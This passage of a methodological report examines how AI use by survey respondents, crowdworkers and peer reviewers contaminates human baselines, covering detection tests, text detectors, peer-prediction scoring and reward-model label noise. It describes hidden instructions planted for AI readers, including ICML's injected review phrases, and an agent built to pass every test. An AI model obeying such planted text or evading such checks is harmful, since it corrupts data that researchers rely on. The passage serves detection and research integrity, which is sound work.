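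Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found a much lower rate on Prolific in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, partly because they looked mainly for full delegation rather than mediation. They put 12 tests into a survey and gave it to 211 people in person and to several AI agents. They kept the five tests that people rarely failed and agents often failed. One checks for unnatural typing, and another hides an instruction in transparent text, which software can read but people can't see. All the commercial agents running on simple instructions failed at least one of the five. The table shows the failure rates for people tested in person and for respondents on seven online platforms.

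| Where respondents came from | Share failing at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| In-person sessions | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 41.0% |

Some of these failures are false alarms. If the tests catch a share s of agents and wrongly flag a share f of people, then

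share of agents = (failure rate − f) / (s − f)

If f is 2.4% and the tests catch every agent, the share of agents is about 4% on Prolific and 40% on CloudResearch Standard/MTurk. The tests caught only two-thirds of runs in which a person assisted ChatGPT Atlas, an AI browser, though a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure. If all agents were that hard to catch, the estimates would rise to about 6% and 60%. The estimates would fall if people working remotely failed the tests more often than people in a supervised session, for example because they pasted text or looked up answers.

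The choice of platform clearly matters, even with samples of only 76 to 205 people. Prolific's failure rate wasn't statistically distinguishable from the in-person group's. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss people who use a chatbot to help with their own answers. A low failure rate is therefore good evidence that participants didn't hand the whole task to a chatbot, but weak evidence that they didn't use one for help.

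An openly advertised survey can be far more vulnerable to AI-generated responses than a vetted panel. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that expected about 60 responses and received 32 in its first three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them.

### Asking people not to use AI and making it harder

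The best experimental evidence on prevention comes from Veselovsky and colleagues, who in July 2023 randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine groups and asked them all to summarise medical abstracts. Workers received no request about AI, an indirect request to use their own words, or a direct request not to use AI. Within each of these conditions, the page showed the abstract as text, showed it as an image, or blocked copying and pasting. The table gives the estimated share of summaries made with AI in each group, based on a classifier's average probability.

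| Request | Ordinary text | Text as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Averaged across the other conditions, the direct request lowered AI use by about six percentage points, using images by about eight, and blocking pasting by about seven. The indirect request lowered it by two points, which wasn't statistically significant. Combining the direct request with either images or blocked pasting cut AI use from 27.6% to about 16%.

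That reduction is worthwhile, but 16% is still enough to distort a baseline. Suppose unaided judges agree with a model on 60% of items, and judges who secretly use AI copy that model's answers. Measured agreement would be 71% if 27.6% of judges secretly used AI, and 66% if 16% did.

The direct request changed what people admitted more than what they appeared to do. With ordinary text and no request, 15.8% said afterwards that they had used ChatGPT. With a direct request, only 3.0% did, although the classifier's estimate of AI use fell by less than four points. Each group had only about 80 people, so these figures are rough. But among 31 workers with strong signs of AI use, such as implausible speed or leftovers from ChatGPT's web page in the text, only 11 admitted it. A project that bans AI should therefore put less trust in its judges' declarations. It may get more honest ones by promising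 that an admission won't affect pay.

Blocking copy and paste also removes a useful sign of AI use, unless the software logs failed attempts. Rilla and colleagues logged them in their main study, where 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, compared with 45% in the pilot. They had also added several other protections, so the drop can't be credited to any one change. One of these protections was a hidden instruction to mention hazelnut ice cream. Sixteen participants mentioned hazelnut, but only two of them scored low on a separate bot check. A few other participants gave identical nonsensical answers and still passed every test.

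Preventing AI use can make the data look worse. Summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for those it labelled human. Among the human-labelled summaries, the direct request lowered keyword retention by 6.2%. The request may have changed how people wrote, or the groups without it may have contained more AI summaries that the classifier had missed. Either way, a project that pays bonuses for polished, complete answers may be rewarding the AI use it has banned.

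The hurdles are probably less effective now than in 2023. Many models can read screenshots, and Rilla and colleagues found that some browser tools get around paste blocking by imitating human typing. Images are also difficult for people with poor sight, and audio instructions exclude some people with hearing loss.

Velutharambath and colleagues warn that telling workers not to use AI may give them the idea. The 2023 experiment found no sign of this for the direct request, and nearly all crowdworkers must know about chatbots by now. The wording still matters, and Rilla and colleagues recommend explaining why the study needs people's own thoughts, asking participants to confirm that they will answer without AI, and inviting them to contact the team if the instructions are unclear. A polite explanation like this takes almost no effort, so every project should include one.

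### Pay, time limits and supervision

There is little evidence that better pay or realistic deadlines reduce AI use. In the survey of researchers, only two respondents said that people use AI less when incentives are right, such as fair pay or enough time for the task. None of the studies described here compared different rates of pay or time limits. The MTurk workers in 2023 earned about $15 an hour, and those in the Prolific experiment £10, yet many still used AI.

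A short time limit could reduce or increase AI use. It leaves workers less time to consult a chatbot, but makes the chatbot's speed more attractive. It also penalises slow readers. A project can test the effect by randomly assigning workers to different limits. It would need about 390 workers per group to detect a fall in AI use from 24% to 16%, and more if it relied on an imperfect classifier to identify AI use.

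Supervision has a stronger rationale, because someone in the room can see whether a judge opens a chatbot. The failure rate for in-person sessions was 2.4%, but Zhang and colleagues used the people in those sessions as their standard for human behaviour, so the figure measures how often the tests wrongly flag people, not how far supervision reduces cheating. Rilla and colleagues also suggest live video sessions in which participants answer aloud, but these have the same cost and selection problems as any supervised session. One researcher in the survey preferred a small in-house group with regular random checks, which may be more realistic for a labelling project.

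### People who need help with language

A strict ban on AI can exclude people who use it to understand the question. Rilla and colleagues count translation as partial mediation, although they recognise that many people use it innocently. Six of the 120 researchers who answered a question about acceptable AI use mentioned support for non-native speakers.

Bot filters can have a similar effect. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman says that what looks like a bot is often a person in another country who speaks little English and wants to earn money from surveys. A project is right to remove the ones who aren't eligible for its survey, but a filter that treats awkward English as a sign of a bot will also remove eligible people.

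Excluding people who rely on translation software can change the result. In a hypothetical example, they make up 15% of the people a project wants to hear from, and 70% of them find a chatbot's answer offensive, compared with 50% of everyone else. The true figure is 53%, but the project would report 50% after excluding them. The error grows with the size of the excluded group and with how far its views differ from everyone else's.

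The project can avoid much of this problem by supplying translations that a competent speaker has checked and letting people answer in their own language. If it can't afford that, it can provide one approved translation tool, log its output, and forbid judges from asking the tool about the verdict. Judges will then be reading AI output before they decide, so a bilingual person should check a sample of the translations for changes in meaning.

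### The dispute over automated survey respondents

Westwood (2025) argues in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that takes surveys by itself. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, the agent passed nearly all the commonly used filters. *Public opinion trends* also quotes his advice to reinvest in methods such as face-to-face interviews.

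Andrew Gordon considers this alarm exaggerated. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, he argues that Westwood has shown what is technically possible, not what is happening on a large scale. He objects that Westwood didn't compare the agent with real participants, and that the agent knew suspiciously many US state capitals. On a managed platform, an agent would also need a verified account with a believable history, and its operator would earn little for the trouble.

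Gordon is a staff researcher at Prolific, which has a commercial interest in people trusting its panel. He helped write Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), a reply to Westwood that the journal *PNAS* rejected. The reply discloses his job and Rothschild's past work advising the company. Both men also helped run the nine-group experiment on Prolific. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to look for independent evidence.

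Gordon's own evidence is a test by Prolific in which 125 people and five AI agents took the same survey, with 25 runs per agent. Prolific's bot check classified every person and every agent run correctly. If the 125 agent runs were independent, a perfect score would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 2.4%. But the runs came from only five agents, so the test is much weaker evidence about agents with a different design.

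Zhang and colleagues' results support Gordon on the better platforms. Their tests caught every agent built by outside experts who hadn't seen the survey. The researchers also confirmed that platforms with low failure rates have enrolment procedures that seem to prevent people from launching many agents. One expert who knew the tests built an agent that they never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned.

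Those economics deter people who want the fee more than people who want to change the result, since 100 fake responses would cost about $620, plus the effort of getting accounts. The 41% failure rate on CloudResearch Standard/MTurk suggests that Westwood's warning already applies to some recruitment platforms. Gordon wrote that no peer-reviewed research had documented large-scale infiltration by agents. The new figures make his claim much harder to defend for the market as a whole, though they don't prove that an agent caused every failed test.

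He is also too optimistic in calling the use of AI for help "fairly straightforward to police". In the experiment from the paper he co-wrote, the strictest measures still left AI use at about 16%. For a baseline collected on a vetted platform, this kind of help is probably the larger risk.

### ICML's separate rules for reviewers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried a different approach in 2026 by letting reviewers say whether they wanted to work with or without AI. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that the organisers had surveyed past reviewers and found them divided. About 40% strongly preferred banning AI, and about 30% strongly preferred allowing it. Around 40% said that losing AI help with writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing. This is a milder form of the refusal to work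 without AI that can affect capability baselines. Only 224 of the 1,600 people contacted for the two surveys replied, so these shares are approximate.

ICML adopted two policies on AI use in reviewing. Policy A banned AI at every stage, apart from incidental use in tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Policy B let reviewers use AI to understand a paper, find related work and polish a finished review, but not to ask AI for a summary, strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors or a draft review. ICML suggested that reviewers under Policy B write down their judgment and reasons outside the AI tool, then use AI only for polishing.

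Authors could require Policy A for their papers, but those who also served as reviewers then had to be willing to follow it themselves. ICML also reserved the right to assign some reviewers at random within these limits, to compare the scores given under each policy. A labelling project would need the same precaution, because people who volunteer to work without AI may also judge differently from those who don't.

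*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced Policy A. They hid an instruction in every paper's PDF for any AI reading the file to include two particular phrases in the review. They picked the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of choosing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A person then checked every flagged review. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001.

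They found 795 violations by 506 reviewers, all of whom had either chosen Policy A or said they would accept either policy. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, who had been required to review in order to submit those papers. This severe penalty also affected co-authors who may have had nothing to do with the reviews.

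The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, including those written under Policy B, so the rate among Policy A reviews must have been higher. The method also misses many violations. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. At 80%, 795 detections would imply about 1,000 reviews that reviewers generated from the PDF and pasted in without removing the phrases. Reviewers who rewrote the AI's text, or asked it only for a verdict, would add to the total number of violations. The method was public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period, so careful violators could avoid detection.

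ICML had no comparison group under a single compulsory rule, so nobody can tell how much offering a choice of policies reduced cheating. The case does show that a voluntary promise and the threat of losing a paper don't stop everyone, and that a total ban is easier to enforce than a partial one. Under Policy B, a trace of AI in the wording could come from permitted polishing, and the organisers had accepted in advance that they couldn't realistically enforce parts of that policy. In 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) instead allowed reviewers to use AI as long as they disclosed it. This avoids banning useful help but depends on the kind of declaration that most of the 31 heavily suspected Prolific workers failed to give.

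A labelling project can hide an instruction in long documents that judges might upload to a chatbot. This is little use for short messages that judges can retype, or for verdicts they give by clicking. For those labels, the project has to look for patterns in the answers themselves. Peer prediction, for example, scores each person's answers against other people's.

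## Checking labels for AI-derived answers without a correct answer to compare

When judges submit labels by clicking, a project has little to inspect for signs of AI use. It usually has no correct answers to compare the labels with either, because it is paying the judges to supply them. It can run a text detector on any written comments, compare judges' labels with one another, or add items designed to expose copying.

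### Why text detectors answer the wrong question

A human baseline requires that a person reached each verdict, but a text detector only estimates whether an AI wrote a passage. A label recorded as a click contains no text to analyse, and a detector can be wrong about a written comment, as in the earlier example of the polished and retyped peer reviews. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), which covers the mathematics of detection, separates three tasks that people often confuse: judging whether a text reads like a machine's, identifying the process that produced it, and confirming who wrote it and in what circumstances. Even if a person is certified as the author of a comment, they may have taken the verdict from an AI.

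Detectors have become good at recognising AI-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English documents written by people, and it flagged none as AI-written. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, got a similar result with an earlier version. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human-written passages, each about 500 words long, while Originality.ai flagged 4%. The three detectors missed 10% to 18% of AI passages when the AI had samples of an author's writing to imitate.

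Human writing that an AI has polished is harder to label. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that after an AI lightly edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero flagged 38%. Saha and colleagues found a rate of just over 3% for polished peer reviews. Much of the gap may come from how each study classified partly AI-written text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI use.

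Desai and colleagues also tested whether AI models can identify the source of a text's ideas, which is closer to what a baseline needs. On a small sample of texts that people wrote in their own words from an AI's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 detected the AI's contribution in 98%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 72% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. But the documents in the full collection averaged 751 words, and a labeller's one-line reason gives a model far less text to analyse. Sending judges' comments to such a model may also reveal the judges' identities. In the same study, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews.

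### How many honest judges a detector would exclude

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, included about 160 human passages of under 50 words, which is closer to the length of a labeller's comment. GPTZero wrongly flagged about 3% of the short product reviews and missed between 1% and 13% of the AI-written ones, depending on which model wrote them. Pangram wrongly flagged about 2% and missed at most 1.5%. These rates are rough because 3% is only a couple of reviews.

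If 1,000 judges each wrote one short comment and 50 of them used AI, a detector with a 3% false-alarm rate and a 12% miss rate would flag 44 of the 50, along with about 28 of the 950 honest judges. Nearly four in ten of the flagged judges would be honest.

More honest judges are excluded if each writes many comments and a single flag is enough to remove them. Over 20 comments, an honest judge's chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%, so the project would lose about 430 of its 950 honest judges. This assumes the errors are independent, but they probably fall repeatedly on people whose style resembles an AI's. In that case the project would exclude fewer people, but those excluded would be less representative of the rest. *Who Wrote This?* describes a test by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven older detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native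 English speakers. Current detectors are much better, but a project still needs to check the error rate on people like its own judges.

### Scoring judges against one another

Peer prediction scores a judge's answers by how they relate to other judges' answers, without using a correct answer. If two people study the same item separately, both of their answers depend on that item, so they should match more often than the two people's answers to different items.

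Counting matches between judges is a poor way to score them because it can give a higher score to someone who doesn't read the comments. If 5% of comments are toxic and honest judges label 90% of comments correctly, two honest judges agree on 82% of them. Someone who marks everything "not toxic" without reading agrees with an honest judge on 86%.

A method called correlated agreement fixes this by taking how often two judges' answers match on the same item and subtracting how often they match on different items. The person who always clicks "not toxic" matches an honest judge equally often in both cases, so the score is zero. Two honest judges match 82% of the time on the same item and about 76% of the time on different items, so their score is 0.06.

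This correction fails when judges copy from an AI, because a chatbot's answers also vary with the item. If two judges copy a chatbot that answers "yes" to half the items, they agree on every item but on only half of the cross-item comparisons, so they score 0.5, far more than the honest pair.

### Grouping items by the AI's label

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, deal with copying by comparing only items to which an AI gave the same label. Their method has four steps:

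1. An AI labels the items, and the organiser groups them by its label.
2. For each item a judge labelled, the organiser picks a random peer who also labelled it, and records 1 if their answers match and 0 if they don't.
3. The organiser then picks a different item that the peer labelled in the same group. If the judge's answer to the first item matches the peer's answer to this one, the organiser subtracts 1.
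4. The organiser averages the results within each group and combines the averages, giving larger groups more weight.

With more than two options, two answers count as a match if they occur on the same item more often than expected by chance.

Suppose "yes" is correct for 70% of the items that the AI marks "yes", and honest judges are right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. Two judges give the same answer to an item when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Each judge says "yes" to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the items, so their answers to different items match with probability 0.62² + 0.38², or about 0.53. The score is the difference between these two probabilities, about 0.15.

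| Judge, compared with an honest peer | Match on the same item | Match across items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest judge | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Judge who copies the AI | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Judge who clicks at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Two copiers also score 0 with each other, because they say "yes" to everything in the group. For questions with two answers, the general formula is

score = 2 × p × (1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

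Here p is the share of the group for which "yes" is true, and d is how much more often a judge says "yes" when it is true than when it is false. For the honest judges, d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Someone who copies a random half of the items has a d of 0.3 and scores about 0.08.

Scores for individual judges are noisy. With about 70 items per judge and one random comparison per item, the standard error is about 0.08. If the organiser excluded everyone who scored below 0.075, halfway between the average scores of copiers and honest judges, they would lose about one honest judge in six. Using more peers and more comparison items for each answer would reduce some of the noise.

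### Tests on toxicity and preference labels

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two collections of real labels. In one, five MTurk workers had labelled each of 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, two ordinary labellers and two experts had compared each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers.

Nobody knew which workers had used AI, so the researchers treated the original labels as honest and replaced some workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied an AI's labels, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% mostly gave the most common label. The table shows how likely each method was to rank a randomly chosen original worker above a randomly chosen cheater when the copiers used GPT-4. Guessing would give a probability of 0.5.

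| Labels | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement, grouped by AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preference | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Grouping made little difference on the social media comments but a large one on the preference labels. In the worst tenth of trials on those labels, ordinary correlated agreement scored 0.43 or less, which is worse than guessing, while the grouped version scored 0.77 or less in its worst tenth. When the copiers used GPT-3.5 on the preference labels, an older technique that estimates each worker's error rates did better than the grouped version, scoring 0.96 against 0.91. The organiser doesn't need AI labels for every item, since labels for half of them were enough for the grouped version to beat ordinary correlated agreement in nearly all the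 tests.

These results are promising, but the simulated copiers took every answer from the AI, and the five models were weaker than today's. Some of the original workers may also have used AI, which would make the method look worse than it is.

The theory treats judges as interchangeable and items as similar. It also assumes that honest answers are related to the AI's only through the correct answer, but prior exposure to AI could make this false. For simple cheats, who answer each item either honestly or without looking, the method also requires that, after grouping, two honest judges still have more in common with each other than two copiers do, or than a copier and an honest judge do.

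The researchers checked that condition with repeated answers from each of the five models. When the organiser used the same model as the copiers, it held in every case except GPT-4 on preference labels. There, two sets of GPT-4's answers shared slightly more information than two people's did (0.256 against 0.225, on a scale where 0 means nothing in common). GPT-4 doesn't always answer the same way twice, so one stored label can't account for everything its copiers share. The method still ranked workers fairly well on those labels, but the exception matters because developers train reward models on preference labels.

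### Three ways the method fails

A judge can label the easy items herself and copy the AI's answers only on the hard ones. Suppose she is sure about half the items and right on 95% of those, and would be right on 65% of the rest. If she copies the AI's answers for the half she is unsure about, her d falls from 0.6 to 0.45 and her score from 0.15 to 0.11, so she keeps three-quarters of an honest judge's score even though half of her labels are the AI's. Zhang and colleagues also construct a case in which judges who blend their own answers with an AI's outscore honest ones. Ruling this out would require the organiser's AI label to account for nearly everything the copied answers have in common, and in their tests it did not.

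Judges may also use a different model from the organiser's. If a second model is right on 80% of the group's items and its errors are unrelated to everyone else's, a judge who copies it scores 0.15 with an honest peer, the same as an honest judge would. Two judges who both copy it score 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 with each other, about three times the honest score. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score with each of several models' labels and keeping the lowest. This worked well when the copiers chose between two models and the organiser had labels from both. A copier who uses a model outside the organiser's set could still go undetected.

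Different models often make the same errors, so an organiser can use its own model as a partial substitute for one it doesn't have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one set of test results and 60% in another. Errors were more alike among more accurate models.

Finally, honest judges can score close to zero because their answers add little to the AI's label. If "yes" is true for 95% of the items that the AI marks "yes", an honest judge's score falls from 0.15 to 0.03, which is hard to distinguish from the score for copying. Better models will make this more common on factual questions. People with minority views have a similar problem, because few of their peers see an item the way they do.

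### Simpler checks

Raw agreement with AI models is the easiest check to calculate, but it penalises judges for correct answers when the models are also correct. Zhang and colleagues tried a version that counts agreement between peers only when their shared answer differs from the AI's label. Its ranking score ranged from 0.47 to 0.94, depending on the labels and the copiers' model, compared with 0.78 to 0.94 for the grouped method. Adding more models helps less than expected because they share many errors.

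Response times are weak evidence of AI use. In a survey about drones reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds, against 372 for everyone else. The researchers had expected them to finish sooner, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Frequent switching between browser tabs was a better sign, but still produced many false alarms and misses. The researchers identified suspects from copying, pasting and self-reports, so they had no proof of who used AI. Their percentages also imply that 41 of the 46 suspects came from MTurk and nearly everyone else from Prolific, so the platforms may explain some of the differences. A labelling project could still use an implausibly fast answer as evidence that nobody read the item.

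Repeating items can make judges who rely on AI seem reliable, since those who follow the same AI answer each time look consistent. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found a related pattern on subjective questions, where spammers were often less random than other annotators and spam filters removed honest people with minority opinions. Repeated items are still useful for finding careless clicking.

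For factual tasks, the most informative simple check is probably to plant items on which models make a known error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Suppose honest judges choose the models' wrong answer on 20% of such items, and judges who copy from a model choose it on 80%. If a project planted ten of these items and flagged anyone who chose the models' wrong answer on six or more, it would catch 97% of the copiers and wrongly flag 0.6% of the honest judges.

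Honest judges may also choose the wrong answers. If they did so half the time, the same rule would flag 38% of them, so the project should first try the items on supervised judges. Shared errors can also come from a faulty question, as *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) notes. The project needs to retest the items whenever popular models change and replace any that leak. Questions of taste or values have no known error to plant. A judge who copies AI answers only on hard items may also answer the planted ones unaided.

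### Excluding, down-weighting or flagging suspect labels

Researchers often act harshly on suspicion. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI-generated responses, 38.6% rejected submissions and the same share blocked workers. For a baseline, a more cautious rule would have three levels:

- **Exclude** a judge's labels when there is direct evidence of copying, such as an admission, text left over from a chatbot's web page, or a result on planted items that supervised judges almost never produce.
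- **Down-weight** the labels when at least two different kinds of check point to copying but neither is conclusive, such as a low peer-prediction score and frequent tab switching.
- **Flag** the labels when only one indirect check looks suspicious. Keep them at full weight, and report the result with and without them.

If a text detector classifies a comment as AI-written, that justifies a flag at most, because the person may still have reached the judgment on their own. The project should check the provenance record for an innocent explanation, such as permitted translation, before taking any action.

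An invented example shows the bias each choice adds. Of 100 judges, 16 copy the tested model's answer on every item. The other 84 judge honestly and agree with the model on 60% of items on average. Of these honest judges, 14 hold views that match most of the model's answers and agree with it on 90% of items, while the other 70 agree on 54%. The checks flag all 16 copiers and those 14 honest judges.

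| Treatment of the 30 flagged judges | Measured agreement with the model | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Keep at full weight | 66% | Copied labels raise it |
| Count at half weight | 61% | Copied labels raise it, and lost honest votes lower it |
| Exclude | 54% | The loss of honest people who agree with the model lowers it |

The correct figure is 60%, so excluding everyone the checks flag creates an error almost as large as leaving the copiers in. Giving them half weight comes close here only because the two errors nearly cancel. Reporting both 54% and 66% is more honest, though the true figure could be lower than both if the checks missed many copiers. If a decision depends on where in that range the true figure lies, the project needs new labels from supervised judges.

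On questions of opinion, excluding or down-weighting annotators can also suppress minority views. *Balancing Quality and Variation* found that removing more annotators reduced the variety of opinions without improving spammer removal, so a project should exclude few people and check which groups they come from. A statistical model can sometimes help instead, such as the one in *NUTMEG* (2025), which separates systematic disagreement between groups from spam but performs poorly when too few members of a minority label an item.

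The project should commit to its exclusion rule before it sees how exclusions would change the result. Jabarian and Imas propose choosing the highest acceptable rate of false accusations first and then setting the detector's threshold to meet it, and the same approach works for label checks. A strict limit is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a rule wrongly excludes fewer than 0.5% of honest judges, a project would have to test it on about 600 supervised people with no false alarms.

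Judges may also change their behaviour once they know about a cut-off score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that most peer-prediction methods encourage honesty only if rewards rise in proportion to the score. A judge who only has to reach a cut-off could do just enough real work to pass and copy the rest.

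## Using unaided judgments to check preference labels and AI judges

A project can compare an audit set, a smaller set of unaided human judgments, with a larger set made by AI or with its help. This measures how much the finished dataset differs from what people would have said without AI, which checks on individual judges can't show. In at least one very large public preference dataset, nearly all of the labels were made by AI or with its help.

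### What people verified in Skywork-Reward-V2

Some developers of open models describe in detail how they combine human and AI preference labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains how a team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Each pair is a conversation with two possible replies, one marked as better. The team kept 26 million pairs and trained eight reward models on them.

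In the first stage, human annotators labelled a "gold" set of pairs. AI models then labelled similar pairs, with some of the gold labels in their prompts as examples. The team trained a reward model on the AI's labels, tested it on the gold set, and looked for more pairs like the ones the reward model got wrong. They repeated this cycle eight times. In the second stage, AI models and reward models sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs with no human annotation.

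Fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs, or at most 2%, went through full human verification. The real number may be much lower. The team had fewer than 20 annotators, who together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

The gold labels weren't unaided either, although Liu and colleagues count them as human annotation. Annotators saw an AI-written description of each pair, which listed the qualities a good reply should have and gave guidelines for choosing. They could also consult search engines and chatbots, but the protocol prohibited full reliance on AI. For many questions with an objective answer, an AI had already marked each reply correct or incorrect before the annotator read it. Marking replies in advance is close to grade 6 on the scale of help described earlier, where the judge sees the AI's verdict first.

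The help seems to have produced better reward models. The team compared three ways of working, starting from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What annotators had | Gain in the reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two replies | 0.4 |
| The same, with AI-written descriptions and guidelines | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

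The gain of 0.4 is too small to interpret, because the three groups of pairs already produced reward models that differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 3.2 is harder to dismiss. One benchmark consists of votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. The new 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 agreed with 77.3% of those votes, while its predecessor agreed with 62.2%. So AI help for annotators can coincide with a reward model that better predicts people's choices.

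Another of the team's comparisons is less convincing because people with AI help had made the gold labels. When the team relabelled the gold pairs by different methods, people without AI tools matched the gold labels on 81% of objective questions. A combination of AI and human labelling matched 87%, or 93% when the AI was also given similar gold examples. Unaided people may have scored lower because they made more mistakes or because they didn't share the AI's preferences, and this comparison can't show which.

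### How many wrong labels a reward model can hide

Many of a reward model's training labels can be wrong without a noticeable drop in its accuracy. Wu tested this on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs, by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of them. He trained reward models from two small language models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested them on 8,552 pairs whose labels he hadn't changed.

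The smaller model's accuracy on the test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. The reward signal, meaning the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, weakened much faster. The smaller model's signal halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%.

The arithmetic of random swaps explains the difference. If a share p of labels prefers answer A and a random share s of all labels is then swapped, the share for A becomes

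p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × s

If 80% of labels favor answer A, flipping a random 10% of the labels lowers that share to 74%. A reward model that fits these labels still scores A higher, so it loses no accuracy. But the best-fitting difference in scores drops from ln(80/20), about 1.39, to ln(74/26), about 1.05. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of this difference, but it affects the training of a language model.

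To check whether the weaker signal mattered in use, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model choose the best. The model trained with half its labels wrong chose answers that were no better than random picks, as scored by the model trained on the original labels. But the scores it gave its own choices kept rising as it chose from more answers, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

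Errors on close calls did the most damage. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gap, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 23% of test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the smallest gap raised that to 40%. This is worrying for projects that use AI drafts, because close calls are also where people's preferences tend to be least stable and a suggestion can sway them most.

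Commercial reward models are usually far larger than Wu's and may tolerate more errors, as his larger model did. The dataset's annotators had also agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, so Wu's swaps added errors to data that was already noisy.

### Labels that all lean towards one AI

Random swaps only imperfectly simulate the influence of AI drafts, because a draft pushes labels toward the answer it recommends rather than in both directions. Suppose 60% of unaided judges prefer answer A. If an AI draft recommends B and one in five of the judges who prefer A switches, 12% of the labels change and A's share falls to 48%, so B becomes the preferred answer. Swapping 12% of the labels at random would leave A ahead with 57.6%.

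When the AI agrees with the majority, its draft widens the gap. If 60% of people prefer A, the AI recommends A, and one in five of those who prefer B switches, support for A rises to 68%. Random swaps weaken the overall reward signal, but labels that lean towards an AI could strengthen it, so a developer who watched for a shrinking gap would miss the problem.

Test accuracy could mislead in the same way. Wu's test labels were unchanged, but projects usually get their training and test labels from the same annotators using the same interface. If both sets are biased towards the AI's preferences, a reward model that has learned those preferences will score well on the test.

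Averaging more labels doesn't remove an error that the judges share. AI drafts may not be the only source of such errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that sustained stress could also shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction, but they have no measurements of stressed annotators.

A project can test whether stored labels lean towards the AI's choices by comparing how often stored labels and fresh unaided labels match those choices. If the unaided labels match on 60% of pairs and the stored labels match on 70%, the stored labels probably lean towards the AI, since random errors would have moved the figure from 60% towards 50%. About 350 independent labels of each kind are enough to detect a difference of that size with 80% power. The two groups of judges need to be similar, because differences between them could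 also produce the gap.

### AI judges that favour the models they taught

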